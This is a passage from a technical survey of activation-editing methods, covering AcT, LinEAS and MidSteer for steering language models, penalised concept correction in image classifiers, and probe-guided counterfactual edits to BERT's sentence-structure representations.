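AcT fits a separate affine map for each entry of the hidden state instead of using a probe or a single direction. It works one layer at a time, applying each layer's maps before fitting the next layer's. A strength setting between 0 and 1 determines what fraction of the way each entry moves toward its mapped value.

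The line can still move states that are already correct too far. In the example, it would move 3 to 4.5. When the aim is to remove a concept such as toxicity, AcT leaves unchanged any value outside the range of the examples it is meant to change. That range is −4 to 0 here, so a state at 3 stays at 3. In practice, this range usually overlaps with the range of the good examples, and AcT still moves good states in the overlap. When the aim is to add a concept, AcT moves every value.

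Rodríguez and colleagues tested AcT on 1,000 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text. It reduced the share of toxic continuations from 4.17% to 0.56% in Gemma2-2B, a factor of 7.5, and from 5.80% to 1.35% in Llama3-8B, a factor of 4.3. The version of ITI that follows the probe normal reduced the share to 0.74% and 1.60%. AcT lowered the models' scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, by 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points.

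The fitted slope contributed little to these good results. A fixed shift by the difference between the averages, estimated layer by layer in the same way, reduced toxicity to 0.54% and 1.38%. On TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions, the full map beat this shift by about one percentage point in Gemma and a third of a point in Llama. The slope made a clearer difference when the task was to add a concept.

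### Fitting all layers together: LinEAS

AcT fits its maps one layer at a time, so it cannot revise an early map that causes trouble later. Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation*, proposed linear end-to-end activation steering (LinEAS), which trains the maps for all layers at once. Each map still applies a separate straight-line function to each entry of the hidden state. The training loss compares edited states from toxic sentences with unedited states from non-toxic ones. For each entry, it sorts both sets of values, pairs them in order and averages the squared gaps, which gives the squared one-dimensional Wasserstein distance. Gradient descent reduces the sum of these distances over all entries and layers.

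The distance an entry moves thus depends on the distributions at every later layer as well as its own. An optional penalty pushes most of the lines back to "no change", so the edit changes far fewer entries. Trained on only 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences, LinEAS reduced Gemma2-2B's toxicity by a factor of 5.5. For that model and a small Qwen model, it matched or beat fine-tuning that used the toxicity classifier as the reward. This is a strong baseline because the same classifier graded the results.

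### Reflecting across the middle: MidSteer

Replacing one concept with another suggests a different distance: as far past the middle as the state was short of it. Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *MidSteer*, analyse this rule together with the usual one for erasing a concept. If u is the direction between the two averages, scaled to length 1, the edited states are

z − (u·z)u to erase the concept, and z − 2(u·z)u to switch it.

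Erasing moves a state at any position p on the axis to 0, while switching reflects it to −p. Switching moves a state at −1 to 1 and a state at −4 to 4, so a firmly wrong state becomes firmly right. But it also moves a state at 3 to −3, which makes a correct state wrong, whereas a fixed shift would push that state too far in the correct direction.

Gaintseva and colleagues prove that both formulas achieve their goals with the smallest possible average change to the hidden states. Erasing must remove every linear relation between the hidden state and the concept, while switching must reverse that relation without weakening it. The proof assumes that the hidden states' entries average zero, have equal variance and don't correlate with one another. For other data, their method LEACE-Switch adjusts the reflection for the correlations. On a single axis, LEACE-Switch reflects each state around the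 average of all examples.

This still swaps both groups, which makes sense only if every example either has the concept or lacks it and the user wants to swap in both directions. MidSteer (minimal disturbance concept steering) drops these requirements. It can turn one concept into another without also doing the reverse, while disturbing unrelated features as little as possible. Gaintseva and colleagues report that it switched concepts more reliably than plain reflection in both language models and image generators. The proofs, like LiSeCo's guarantee, concern hidden states, not the output.

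### How the output responds to strength

The clearest dose-response results come from the AcT experiments on adding a concept. Rodríguez and colleagues chose seven concepts, including football, and fitted the maps on 700 sentences about each concept and 700 about other things. Gemma2-2B then wrote 500 sentences at each strength tested, and another language model judged whether the concept was present. With AcT, the concept appeared more often as the strength increased to about 1, the full map, where it was typically present in 87% of sentences. Beyond that, the text quickly became less fluent and the concept appeared less often.

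An edit that is too strong can lose the concept it was meant to add. A linear probe would not detect this, because its score keeps rising as a state moves further along the probe normal.

The best strength also varied by method and task:

| Task and model | ITI along the probe normal | Fixed shift between averages | AcT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less toxicity, Gemma2-2B | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Less toxicity, Llama3-8B | 3 | 1 | 1 |
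| More truthfulness, Gemma2-2B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| More truthfulness, Llama3-8B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Adding a concept, Gemma2-2B | about 5 | about 2.5 | about 1 |

The numbers multiply different vectors, so only those in the same column are comparable. ITI's best strength varied fourfold, partly because the best type of layer to edit also changed. A user who applied Gemma's toxicity setting to truthfulness would have made the edit four times too strong. The fixed shift worked at its natural strength, the distance between the averages, except when the task was to add a concept, which required two and a half times that distance. AcT needed no adjustment, which is a stronger argument for it than its small lead in accuracy.

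For some edits, any strength large enough to be useful may also damage the model's general language ability. In their toxicity comparison, Rodríguez and colleagues considered only strengths that raised perplexity on Wikipedia text by less than 1. Within that limit, ActAdd, which takes its vector from a single pair of prompts, reduced Gemma's toxicity at most from 4.17% to 3.96%.

Judging an edit's strength by the target behaviour alone is risky, because broken text can score well. In the LinEAS experiments, two rival methods reduced toxicity but damaged the models so badly that Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues discounted the results, since random sentences aren't toxic either. Similarly, a model can score as truthful on TruthfulQA by answering "I have no comment". Finding the strongest useful edit requires a second measure, such as fluency or informativeness, that gets worse when the edit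 goes too far.

Even a well-chosen strength may not suit a whole answer. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) attributes much of the damage from steering to keeping settings fixed throughout generation. Its method, DIRECTER, edits the stored values that later tokens use to attend to the prompt, and adjusts the strength at each step based on how plausible the model's next token is.

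## Correcting concepts in image classifiers by penalised gradient descent

Penalised gradient descent does not need the linear probe or target score that the closed-form edit requires. Laguna and colleagues tested it on image classifiers and on synthetic data. Correcting concepts this way made ordinary networks better at recognising animals, but it did not improve networks that classify chest X-rays.

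### Trading the probe's error against distance

The procedure starts with a network that has finished training without any concept labels. Laguna and colleagues train a probe on a smaller set of labelled examples, about 5,400 images for one of their X-ray collections. For an input with hidden state z and a desired concept value c′, they then look for the state z′ that minimises

λ L(q(z′), c′) + d(z, z′)

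and pass it to the upper layers. Here q is the probe, d is a distance and L is the cross-entropy loss. For a concept that should be present, this loss is −ln p′, where p′ is the probability the probe gives the concept at z′. The weight λ determines how far it is worth moving to reduce the loss. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell used a similar objective in 2017 to explain automated decisions by finding a small change to the input that would reverse the outcome.

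The search starts at z′ = z and takes gradient steps. Suppose a linear probe gives z a score of −2, which is a probability of 12%, the probe normal w has length 1, λ is 0.8 and d is the squared distance. The loss pushes z′ along w with a force of λ(1 − p′), which is 0.70 at the start. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step has length 0.07. The distance term then pulls z′ back with a force of twice the distance covered, or 0.14. The push has hardly changed, so the second step has length 0.056. The steps keep shrinking until the push and pull balance, 0.34 away from z. Laguna and colleagues stop when the total change in the entries of z′ in one step falls below a threshold, or after a maximum number of steps.

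### Where the search ends with a linear probe

With one linear probe, we can work out the end point without running the search. As with the closed-form edit, the answer lies along the probe normal, so z′ = z + αw. Setting the slope of the objective to zero gives, for squared distance,

α = λ(1 − p′)/2, and therefore s′ = s + λ‖w‖²(1 − p′)/2,

where s and s′ are the scores before and after the edit. Since p′ = σ(s′), the unknown appears on both sides, but a computer can solve one equation in one unknown almost instantly. The result is the closed-form edit with target score t = s′. Gradient descent finds the same edit by a longer route, and λ sets the target indirectly.

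That target can be low. In the example, the experiments' default of λ = 0.8 raises the probability only from 12% to 16%. The largest value that Laguna and colleagues tried, 3.2, raises it to 29%. Reaching 50% would require λ = 8, and 88% about 67. An edit can therefore minimise the objective while the probe still predicts that the concept is absent.

The edit's length, α‖w‖, also cannot exceed λ‖w‖/2, because 1 − p′ is always below 1. With λ = 0.8 and ‖w‖ = 1, no state moves further than 0.4, whether its score is −2 or −20. States that are badly wrong end up furthest from the desired reading, whereas the closed-form edit with a fixed target moves every state to the same score.

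These results assume squared distance. The paper says only "Euclidean distance", which could also mean the distance itself, and the choice matters a great deal. Unsquared distance pulls z′ back with a constant force of 1, even right next to z. The state doesn't move at all unless the initial push, λ‖w‖(1 − p), exceeds 1. If it does, z′ moves until the push has fallen to 1, which happens at

p′ = 1 − 1/(λ‖w‖).

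This formula does not depend on the starting state, so every state that moves ends at the same probability, and states already past that probability stay where they are. LiSeCo uses the same rule, here with a minimum score of ln(λ‖w‖ − 1). The table compares the two distances for a state that starts at 12%, with ‖w‖ = 1.

| λ | Squared distance: new probability | Length of edit | Unsquared distance: new probability | Length of edit |
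|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13% | 0.09 | 12% | 0 |
| 0.4 | 14% | 0.17 | 12% | 0 |
| 0.8 | 16% | 0.34 | 12% | 0 |
| 1.6 | 20% | 0.64 | 38% | 1.49 |
| 3.2 | 29% | 1.13 | 69% | 2.79 |

Anyone reproducing the experiments should check which distance the published code uses and whether L sums or averages the concept losses. The formula does not specify whether to sum or average, and with 85 concepts, averaging would make λ effectively 85 times smaller.

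The choice of optimiser matters less. The paper's pseudocode shows plain gradient steps, but its text names Adam, which rescales the step for each entry separately. If w = (3, 4), Adam's first step changes both entries by the same amount, which moves the edit off the line along w. With squared distance and a linear probe, the objective has only one minimum, and Adam should reach it if it runs long enough. If it stops early, part of the edit is perpendicular to w and doesn't change the probe's reading.

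### Squared error and the closed-form limit

For a numerical concept, the natural loss is the squared error, (s′ − t)². Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, solved this case for changes to a model's input, and the algebra is the same for hidden states. With squared distance, the best edit is

δ = (t − s) w / (1/λ + ‖w‖²).

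This is the closed-form edit with 1/λ added to the denominator. It covers a fraction λ‖w‖²/(1 + λ‖w‖²) of the way to the target, which for ‖w‖ = 1 is 44% at λ = 0.8 and 76% at λ = 3.2. The edit approaches the full closed-form shift as λ grows but always falls a little short. (Pawelczyk and colleagues put the weight on the distance instead of the loss. Their appendix loses a factor when it simplifies the solution, and it concludes that a particular finite weight reaches the target exactly. For a probe normal of length 5, that weight covers only 96% of the way.)

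Wachter's method corrects the shortfall by adjusting the weight until the score reaches its target. Laguna and colleagues keep λ fixed, so the final probe score varies across inputs and probes.

Pawelczyk and colleagues also show that, for linear scores, the penalised method can produce the same change as DeepFool, which was designed to fool classifiers. The distance penalty therefore doesn't stop an edit from changing the probe's output without changing the concept.

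### Why λ depends on the probe

Doubling the probe's weights while keeping the target score fixed shortens the closed-form edit but lengthens the penalised one, because the penalised edit's push is proportional to ‖w‖.

With squared distance and λ = 0.8, the original probe moves the same state, two units from the decision boundary, by 0.34. Doubling the probe's weights and constant changes the state's score to −4 and increases the move to 0.74. Multiplying them by ten instead increases the move to 2, exactly to the boundary. All three probes classify every input identically. If the distance is unsquared, the original probe does not move the state, while the doubled one moves it by 1.74.

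The length of w depends on the scale of the hidden state as well as on the probe's training. If one layer's values are ten times larger than another's, a probe needs weights ten times smaller to give the same scores, and ‖w‖² falls by a factor of 100. A value of λ that works at one layer may have almost no effect at another. Reporting the probe's output after the edit and the distance moved, rather than λ alone, would make results comparable.

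### Intervenability

To measure whether corrections help, Laguna and colleagues define the intervenability of a network as

E[ Lʸ(g(h(x)), y) − Lʸ(g(z′), y) ],

where y is the true answer, Lʸ is the loss of the network's output, and E is the average over examples and over the concept values someone might supply. It is the average fall in the network's loss after an edit. In their standard test, they choose some concepts at random, set them to their true values and ask the probe to keep its current readings for the rest.

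Suppose a patient has an abnormal finding and an edit raises the network's predicted probability of an abnormality from 5% to 68%. The cross-entropy loss falls from 3.00 to 0.39, so this patient contributes 2.61 to the average. A patient whose output does not change contributes 0. If the edit instead lowered the probability from 5% to 1%, the patient would contribute −1.61.

A network can score near zero without being flawed. Laguna and colleagues point out that a well-trained network should ignore concepts that don't help predict the answer. Supplying the true values also adds little if the hidden states already encode the concepts almost perfectly.

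The formula also contains z′, so the score depends on the whole editing procedure. An edit that is too short, or that follows a poor probe, gives a low score even if the network relies heavily on the concept. Intervenability measures the network and the editing algorithm together, so a low value doesn't show which of them failed.

### Seven data sets

In their synthetic data, a random neural network turns 1,500 input features into 30 yes-or-no concepts, each present in half the examples, and another random network computes the answer from those concepts. The real data sets include animals (Animals with Attributes 2, or AwA2), birds (CUB), everyday objects (CIFAR-10) and chest X-rays from two American hospitals (CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR). Laguna and colleagues also used ImageNet, which has over a million photographs, to test a version of their method that retrains the network to respond to edits.

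They repeated each experiment with ten random seeds and plotted performance against the number of concepts corrected. Their main measure was AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance. The table shows the results for ordinary networks without retraining.

| Data | Examples | Concepts | Average AUROC of the concept probes | Did corrections help? |
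|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 50,000 | 30 | 0.716 | Yes |
| AwA2 | 37,322 | 85 | 0.991 | Yes |
| CUB | 11,788 | 112 | not reported | Yes |
| CIFAR-10 | 60,000 | 143 | 0.713 | Yes |
| CheXpert | 49,408 | 13 | not reported | No |
| MIMIC-CXR | 54,276 | 13 | 0.743 | No |

In one example from AwA2, a network misclassifies a grizzly bear as an otter. After a user corrects several attributes that the probe predicted incorrectly, the network predicts "grizzly bear". Using the same procedure to set false attribute values for a correctly classified grizzly makes the network predict "polar bear".

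The animal and bird results are weaker evidence than they look, because both data sets give every image of a species the same attributes, whether or not they are visible in that photograph. A full set of true attributes therefore nearly identifies the species, and editing towards it may just move the hidden state towards one typical of that species. The network would then improve even if it had never used "has stripes" as a separate concept. The CIFAR-10 results are also limited, because the "true" concept values were themselves predictions from a model that matches images with text.

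The synthetic data avoid both problems because each answer depends on the concepts by construction. Corrections helped there, though much less than in a concept bottleneck model, whose structure matches how the data were generated. In a second version of the data, 90 additional, unobserved concepts also influenced the answer. The ordinary network then outperformed the bottleneck model, which had to predict the answer from the observed concepts alone.

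### Stronger edits and the drift away from real states

Laguna and colleagues varied λ from 0.2 to 3.2 on the synthetic and AwA2 data. Edits helped at every value, and higher values helped more. They used 0.8 in the main experiments as a typical value and didn't tune it.

A plot of hidden states from synthetic examples, along the two directions in which the states vary most, shows the effect of the edits. At λ = 0.2, the edited states stayed mostly among the originals, but at 0.4 many had left that region. The default λ is 0.8, so the main results on these data probably come from states unlike those the network produces by itself.

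Performance kept improving anyway, whereas strong edits quickly spoil the text of language models. The architecture probably explains this difference. The synthetic experiments edit the last hidden layer, which is followed only by a weighted sum and a sigmoid. If the probe normal points even roughly the right way, moving further along it keeps pushing the output in the same direction, and no further hidden layers can respond erratically to the unfamiliar state. The AwA2 network has two layers above the edit, so far less can go wrong than in the dozens of layers of a language model. These experiments therefore provide little evidence about how far one can safely push a state in the middle of a deep network.

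On AwA2, performance improved faster when corrections started with the concepts the probe was least sure of than when concepts were chosen at random. On the synthetic data, the order made no difference, presumably because all the concepts there are about equally hard to predict and equally useful.

### Curved probes and cosine distance

A nonlinear probe can detect concepts that no weighted sum of the hidden state's entries can. Suppose a concept is present when two entries, z₁ and z₂, have the same sign. No straight line separates the states with the concept from those without it, but the score s = z₁z₂ does. The state (2, −0.5) has a score of −1, which gives the concept a probability of 27%. With squared distance and λ = 3.2, the penalised search ends at about (2.20, 0.45), where the probability is 73%.

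The path to that point is curved. At the start, the gradient of the score is (−0.5, 2), so the first step lowers z₁. Once z₂ becomes positive, increasing z₁ raises the score, and z₁ finishes above where it began. The finished edit is parallel to the gradient at its endpoint, but finding that endpoint requires the search. The search may also settle in a local minimum, a state better than its neighbours but not the best overall.

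Laguna and colleagues compared linear probes with nonlinear ones, which were small neural networks with one hidden layer. Edits guided by the nonlinear probes improved performance more on both the synthetic data and AwA2. These probes may follow the concept more accurately, or their scores may have steeper gradients. Steeper gradients would produce longer edits at the same λ, and longer edits helped on both data sets. Separating the two explanations would require comparing edits of equal length.

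Laguna and colleagues also tried replacing the distance function with cosine distance, 1 − cos θ, which depends only on the angle θ between two vectors. Corrections to ordinary networks then helped visibly less on the synthetic data and slightly lowered the AUROC on AwA2. The researchers suggest choosing a distance that suits the network's hidden states.

Cosine distance may also have contributed, because it doesn't penalise lengthening a vector without turning it. If w = (1, 1) and b = −6, the state (3, 1) has a score of −2. Doubling the state to (6, 2) raises the score to 2, a probability of 88%, at a cosine distance of zero. The search can keep raising the probe's score by making the vector longer than any the upper layers have received.

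### Why the X-ray networks did not respond

The X-ray networks predicted whether a radiologist's report contained any finding. Twelve of the thirteen concepts are abnormalities such as edema, fracture or pneumonia, and the other is the presence of a medical device. Correcting a network's hidden state to show that a patient has pneumonia should therefore raise the predicted probability of a finding. Yet correcting concepts did not improve the ordinary networks on either data set.

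Weak probes are an obvious suspect. On MIMIC-CXR, their average AUROC was 0.743, far below the 0.991 on AwA2. But the probes for the synthetic data and CIFAR-10 did slightly worse, at 0.716 and 0.713, and edits helped there. (These figures come from probes fitted separately for evaluation, so the ones that guided the edits may have differed a little.)

Relative to chance, the X-ray probes were not clearly worse than the synthetic-data probes, although their area under the precision-recall curve was much lower (0.170 on MIMIC-CXR, against 0.710 on the synthetic data). This area is higher when a probe finds more of the positive cases with fewer false alarms, and its chance level equals the share of examples that have the concept. That share is 50% for the synthetic concepts and probably about 5% for the X-ray concepts, judging by the small average squared error of the X-ray probes' probabilities.

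The rarity of some concepts could still have made the corrections ineffective. If a concept is absent from 95% of X-rays, most corrections replace a probability of a few percent with zero, which gives the network almost no information. The informative corrections are those where the concept is present, and they require moving the hidden state much further. With squared distance, ‖w‖ = 1 and λ = 0.8, the edit raises a probability of 5% to only 7%. The paper doesn't report the probes' outputs after the edits, and it varied λ only on the synthetic and AwA2 data, so the X-ray edits may have been too small.

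Laguna and colleagues offer a different explanation, that the networks may not rely strongly on these concepts. This is plausible because a network can learn to detect abnormalities from overall texture or image quality without identifying the disease. Its hidden states would still correlate with pneumonia, since images with pneumonia are abnormal. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists such correlations as one of the two main challenges for probing.

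The best evidence for their explanation comes from retraining. When they trained only the layers above the edit to respond to it, corrections clearly helped on both X-ray data sets. The hidden states and the default λ were unchanged, so the edited states must have carried usable information about the concepts, which the original upper layers did not use. This counts against the possibility that the probes were useless. The edits may still have been too small, because retrained layers can learn to amplify a shift too small to affect the original layers.

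The network's lack of reliance on the concepts may not be the whole explanation. Laguna and colleagues also built a bottleneck version of the MIMIC-CXR network, with new upper layers that computed the answer from the probe's concept predictions alone. Correcting those predictions still helped only slightly, if at all. Perhaps the upper layers, having been trained on uncertain predictions, could not make good use of a definite yes or no.

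*Measuring What Matters* (2026), which tested several concept models on synthetic images of robots, documents another way a correction can have little effect. One of the models, ProbCBM, replaces a corrected concept with a learned vector for "present" or "absent". These vectors were trained only to match the model's concept detector, and they ended up nearly identical. Switching between them hardly changed the input to the final classifier, so its answer rarely changed. The X-ray edits could have failed for a similar reason if they were very small.

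On balance, the X-ray results show that the original upper layers did not respond usefully to the edits, but larger edits in the same directions might still have an effect. One check that takes little compute would be to calculate the dot product of the unit-length probe normal and the gradient of the network's output with respect to z. This gives the rate at which the output changes as the state moves along the probe normal. A value near zero on most X-rays would suggest that the network doesn't use that direction, while a large value would suggest that the edits were too short.

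### Missing baselines

The experiments edited only one layer in each network, so they can't show whether the X-ray networks would have responded to edits at another depth. They also lacked a closed-form baseline, which takes only a few lines of code for a linear probe. Shifting each state directly to a fixed probe score, such as 2, would have removed the uncertainty about λ and guaranteed that the probe would output the corrected value.

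More recent work on concept models offers several useful comparisons but does not repeat these X-ray experiments. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) shifts hidden states directly along a concept's direction, without an optimiser, and measures the change in the network's relative scores for two classes, such as beagle and English foxhound. The paper introduced this direct shift because its other method, which rebuilds the hidden state from a list of concept strengths, loses information.

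*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) adds a control to check whether edits help because of what the concepts mean. It raises the values of the concepts present in an image, then repeats the test with shuffled concept labels, keeping the number of concepts per image and the overall frequency of each concept the same. If the shuffled edits helped equally, the concepts' meaning could not explain the improvement. The paper also finds that stronger edits do much more collateral damage. This result may not carry over to an ordinary hidden state, because the edits change a bottleneck's own concept units. It is still a reason to count the answers an edit spoils as well as those it corrects.

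*Intervening in Black Box* (2025) approximates an existing classifier with a concept bottleneck model and replaces concepts that cause confusion between classes. It also reports how the original classifier's accuracy changes on classes that the intervention did not target.

Accuracy after correction also depends on who or what supplies the corrections. Laguna and colleagues always used the recorded labels as corrections, which for the X-rays came from software that reads radiologists' reports. In the robot benchmark of *Measuring What Matters*, a concept bottleneck model was right 83.9% of the time before any correction. Correcting at most one concept per robot raised this to 95.2% when the corrections were perfect, to 89.8% when an expert made them and to 84.7% when a language model did.

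## Searching for counterfactual embeddings of sentence structure in BERT

The third family of algorithms drops the distance term from the penalised objective and follows only the gradient of the probe's error. It came out of research on whether language models use the sentence structure that probes detect in the models' hidden states.

Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, tried an early version on an LSTM, a network that processes a sentence one word at a time and carries its hidden state forward from each word to the next. To continue "An official estimate issued in 2003" with "suggests" and not "suggest", the LSTM has to retain the information that the subject is singular across three other words. They trained probes to predict the verb's number (singular or plural) from the hidden states. In sentences where the LSTM later gave the wrong verb form a higher probability,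 the probes were already less accurate at the subject.

They therefore made the correction at the subject. After the LSTM had processed the subject, they measured the gap between each probe's prediction and the right answer, and moved the hidden states a small step along the gradient to reduce that gap. The LSTM then processed the rest of the sentence. In the example, it gave "suggest" a slightly higher probability than "suggests" without the edit, but gave "suggests" a clearly higher probability with it.

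Across the test set, the edit raised the share of ordinary sentences with the right verb form from 78.1% to 85.4%. For nonsense sentences, which keep the grammar but swap the content words at random, the share rose from 70.7% to 75.6%. These gains amount to only 3 of 41 ordinary sentences and 18 of 369 nonsense ones, though Giulianelli and colleagues describe the effect as strong. The better evidence is that probes also became more accurate on the words between subject and verb. In some parts of the network this improvement grew as the sentence went on, so the LSTM was evidently carrying the correction forward.

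### From one verb to a whole sentence

Tucker, Qian and Levy wanted to edit the structure of an entire sentence. They used BERT, a transformer trained to fill in missing words, in which each token can attend to the tokens before and after it. One of their test sentences was "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling", with a mask token in place of the blank. The missing word is "were" if the woman saw that both were falling, and "was" if she saw the boy and, separately, the dog was falling.

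Linguists draw each reading as a tree that links words directly related by grammar. The number of links between two words depends on the reading. Under common conventions, the counts for this sentence include:

| Pair of words | Reading with "were" | Reading with "was" |
|---|---|---|
| boy, dog | 1 | 3 |
| boy, falling | 1 | 2 |
| dog, falling | 2 | 1 |
| saw, boy | 2 | 1 |

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, had already built probes for such trees. Their distance probe multiplies the hidden states hᵢ and hⱼ of two words by a trained matrix B and predicts the number of links between them as

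‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖².

Their depth probe uses ‖Bhᵢ‖² to predict how many links separate a word from the top of the tree. In the larger version of BERT, the distance probe recovered up to 82.5% of the links in newspaper sentences. With the best baseline, which put a random, untrained layer on top of simple word vectors, it recovered 59.8%.

The closed-form shift does not cover these probes. Although B is linear, both probes square its output, so neither has a single probe normal. The direction that changes a predicted distance fastest is BᵀB(hᵢ − hⱼ), which depends on the two words' current embeddings. A ten-word sentence also has 45 pairs of words, and the edit has to make all their distances match one tree.

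### The search

Tucker and colleagues copy BERT's hidden states at one layer and use the optimiser Adam to change the copy, reducing the error between the probe's predictions and the chosen tree. They then run the remaining layers on the changed copy and compare the probabilities of words such as "was" and "were".

In a toy version, B leaves vectors unchanged, "boy" is at (0, 0) and "dog" is at (1, 1), so the predicted distance is 2. The reading with "were" requires a distance of 1, so the search moves the two words closer together, to about (0.15, 0.15) and (0.85, 0.85). The reading with "was" requires a distance of 3, so the search moves them apart, to about (−0.11, −0.11) and (1.11, 1.11). In the real search, many required distances affect each word at once.

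The search uses a learning rate of 0.0001 and stops after 5,000 consecutive steps without a reduction in error. Shorter limits, down to 50 steps, gave similar results in brief trials. Only the starting point and the stopping rule keep the edited states near the originals. Adam changes each entry by at most roughly the learning rate per step, so an entry needs about 10,000 steps to move by 1.

This stopping rule suits tree distances because they are specific numbers, so the error can reach its minimum when the probe predicts them. With a yes-or-no probe and cross-entropy loss, the error keeps falling as the score rises, so the search could keep pushing the state outward for a very long time.

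A single search took under a minute on a desktop graphics card. Running 80 at once brought the average below a second.

### Why Adam leaves the probe normal

With a linear probe, plain gradient descent would find the nearest valid state even without a penalty. Every step is a multiple of the probe normal w, so their sum is too, and the search ends at the closed-form edit. Adam leaves the line along w because it rescales each entry's step separately, using running averages of recent gradients. *Old Optimizer, New Norm* (2024) points out that without those averages, Adam uses only the sign of each entry of the gradient.

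Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues (2017), in *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning*, worked out where this leads for a class of least-squares problems. They were studying how networks learn their weights, but the algebra also applies to moving one linear probe score from s to t. Adam ends at

δ = (t − s) sign(w) / ‖w‖₁,

where sign(w) replaces each weight with +1 or −1 and ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026), in *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, prove that sign-based descent reaches this solution if its steps shrink suitably, and they confirm numerically that Adam does too. Of all the edits that reach the target, this one has the smallest maximum change to any single entry. The closed-form edit has the smallest length.

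In the earlier example with w = (3, 4), a score of −5 and a target of 2, the closed-form edit was (0.84, 1.12), with length 1.40. Adam's edit is (1, 1), which is only slightly longer at 1.41. The difference is larger when the weights are very uneven. If a probe gives one entry a weight of 10 and 1,023 others a weight of 0.1, Adam's edit is about three times as long as the closed-form one, and it changes every low-weight entry as much as the high-weight one.

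Unlike the penalised search, this search has no distance term to pull the state back to the line along w. The formula covers only a single linear score. The syntax probes combine many nonlinear scores, but Adam rescales their gradient entries in the same way. The search therefore finds a nearby state that gives the desired probe output, but not necessarily the nearest one.

### What changed in BERT's predictions

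Tucker and colleagues tested the original BERT, which fills in missing words, and a version that other developers had fine-tuned to answer questions by picking out part of a text. For each model, they trained a depth probe, a distance probe, and two- and three-layer versions of the distance probe. They trained these separately for each of the 25 levels of hidden states (the initial embedding and the output of 24 layers), using 5,000 sentences with known trees. They then ran the search on four sets of ambiguous sentences.

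| Model | Sentences | Example | What the structure decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing words | 243 | The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling. | A singular or plural verb |
| Missing words | 60 | When the dog scratched the vet ___ ran. | An adverb ("immediately") or a new subject ("she") |
| Question answering | 192 | The smart women and rich men who were desperate bribed the judge. Who was desperate? | Both groups or only the men |
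| Question answering | 144 | The girl saw the boy with the telescope. Who had the telescope? | The girl or the boy |

In the missing-word model, edits guided by the three-layer distance probe changed the predictions as intended. In the sentences about the boy and the dog, editing towards the plural reading significantly raised the probability of plural words at layers 6 to 14, among others. At layers 4 to 21, it raised that probability more than editing towards the singular reading did. The second comparison is more reliable because any general damage from editing should affect both readings. In the sentences about the vet, edits towards the two readings produced the intended difference at layers 5 to 19, and edits towards the adverb reading raised the probability of adverbs above its unedited level at layers 4 to 13. In one of these sentences, BERT originally predicted "it" or "they". An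 edit at layer 5 either shifted its predictions towards adverbs such as "suddenly" or made nouns and pronouns even more likely, depending on the chosen tree.

The linear distance probe worked less well than the multi-layer ones. This counts against the common advice to keep probes simple, at least when they are used for editing. The depth probe produced no consistent change.

Edits made with any of the four probes hardly changed the question-answering model's answers, which depended more on which layer was edited than on which reading the edit targeted. Yet the probes for this model were accurate, and trees reconstructed from its edited states had the intended structure. Tucker and colleagues tentatively concluded that the model might have stopped using this structural information after fine-tuning.

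### Is the search only an attack on the probe?

Gradient descent on a classifier's input is also a way to make adversarial examples, so the search could have found states that fool the probe without representing a different sentence structure. Adam makes the search more like such an attack, because for a linear probe its direction, sign(w), is also the direction of the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a standard attack on image classifiers.

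Tucker and colleagues reply to this objection that adversarial images usually make a classifier give a wrong answer through changes too small for people to notice, whereas they are looking for states that change the outputs of both the probe and the model. They add that because their sentences are ambiguous, they are only steering BERT from one valid reading to another. If an edit changes the probe's output but not the model's, they consider that a useful sign that the two rely on different features.

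The first argument is about their aim rather than their algorithm, since the search minimises only the probe's error. The second is about the choice of target, and even with a valid target, the search may still end at a state BERT would never produce for that reading.

The missing-word results are a better reply to the objection that the edits merely exploit quirks of the probe. The search had no access to the later layers, so there would be no reason for such an edit to make "were" more likely under one tree than under the other at eighteen layers in a row. The objection is stronger against the null results. When only the probe's output changes, the model may not use sentence structure, or the search may have found a state that exploits the probe's quirks. Comparing the edited states with those from an unambiguous sentence, such as "The woman saw that the boy and the dog ___ falling", would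 be one way to tell these two explanations apart.

In *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models*, Davies, Jiang and Zhai (2023) accept the comparison with adversarial attacks and use two of them to edit BERT's hidden states. These are FGSM and projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated steps but stays within a fixed distance of the original state. They took the idea from Kos, Fischer and Song, who had altered an image generator's hidden states to fool a classifier trained on them. The generator decoded the altered states into images that resembled the target class. An attack on a hidden state can thus change what it represents, at least in a network trained to reconstruct its input. Later work, including *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024), compares such attacks with other editing methods.

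### Information stored more than once

A later paper, *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (Tucker, Eisape and colleagues, 2022), offered another explanation for why the edits did not change the question-answering model's output. A hidden state may contain two copies of a sentence's structure, and the later layers may use one while the probe uses the other. Editing through the probe would then leave the output unchanged even though the model uses sentence structure.

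To test whether BERT stores sentence structure redundantly, the researchers split its 768-entry hidden states at layer 4 into halves and estimated how much information each half contains about the depth of words in the syntax tree. In the missing-word model, the first half contained 2.2 nats (a unit of information), the second contained 2.6, and the two together contained only 2.7. If the halves had held separate information, the total would have been about 4.8. The question-answering model showed the same pattern.

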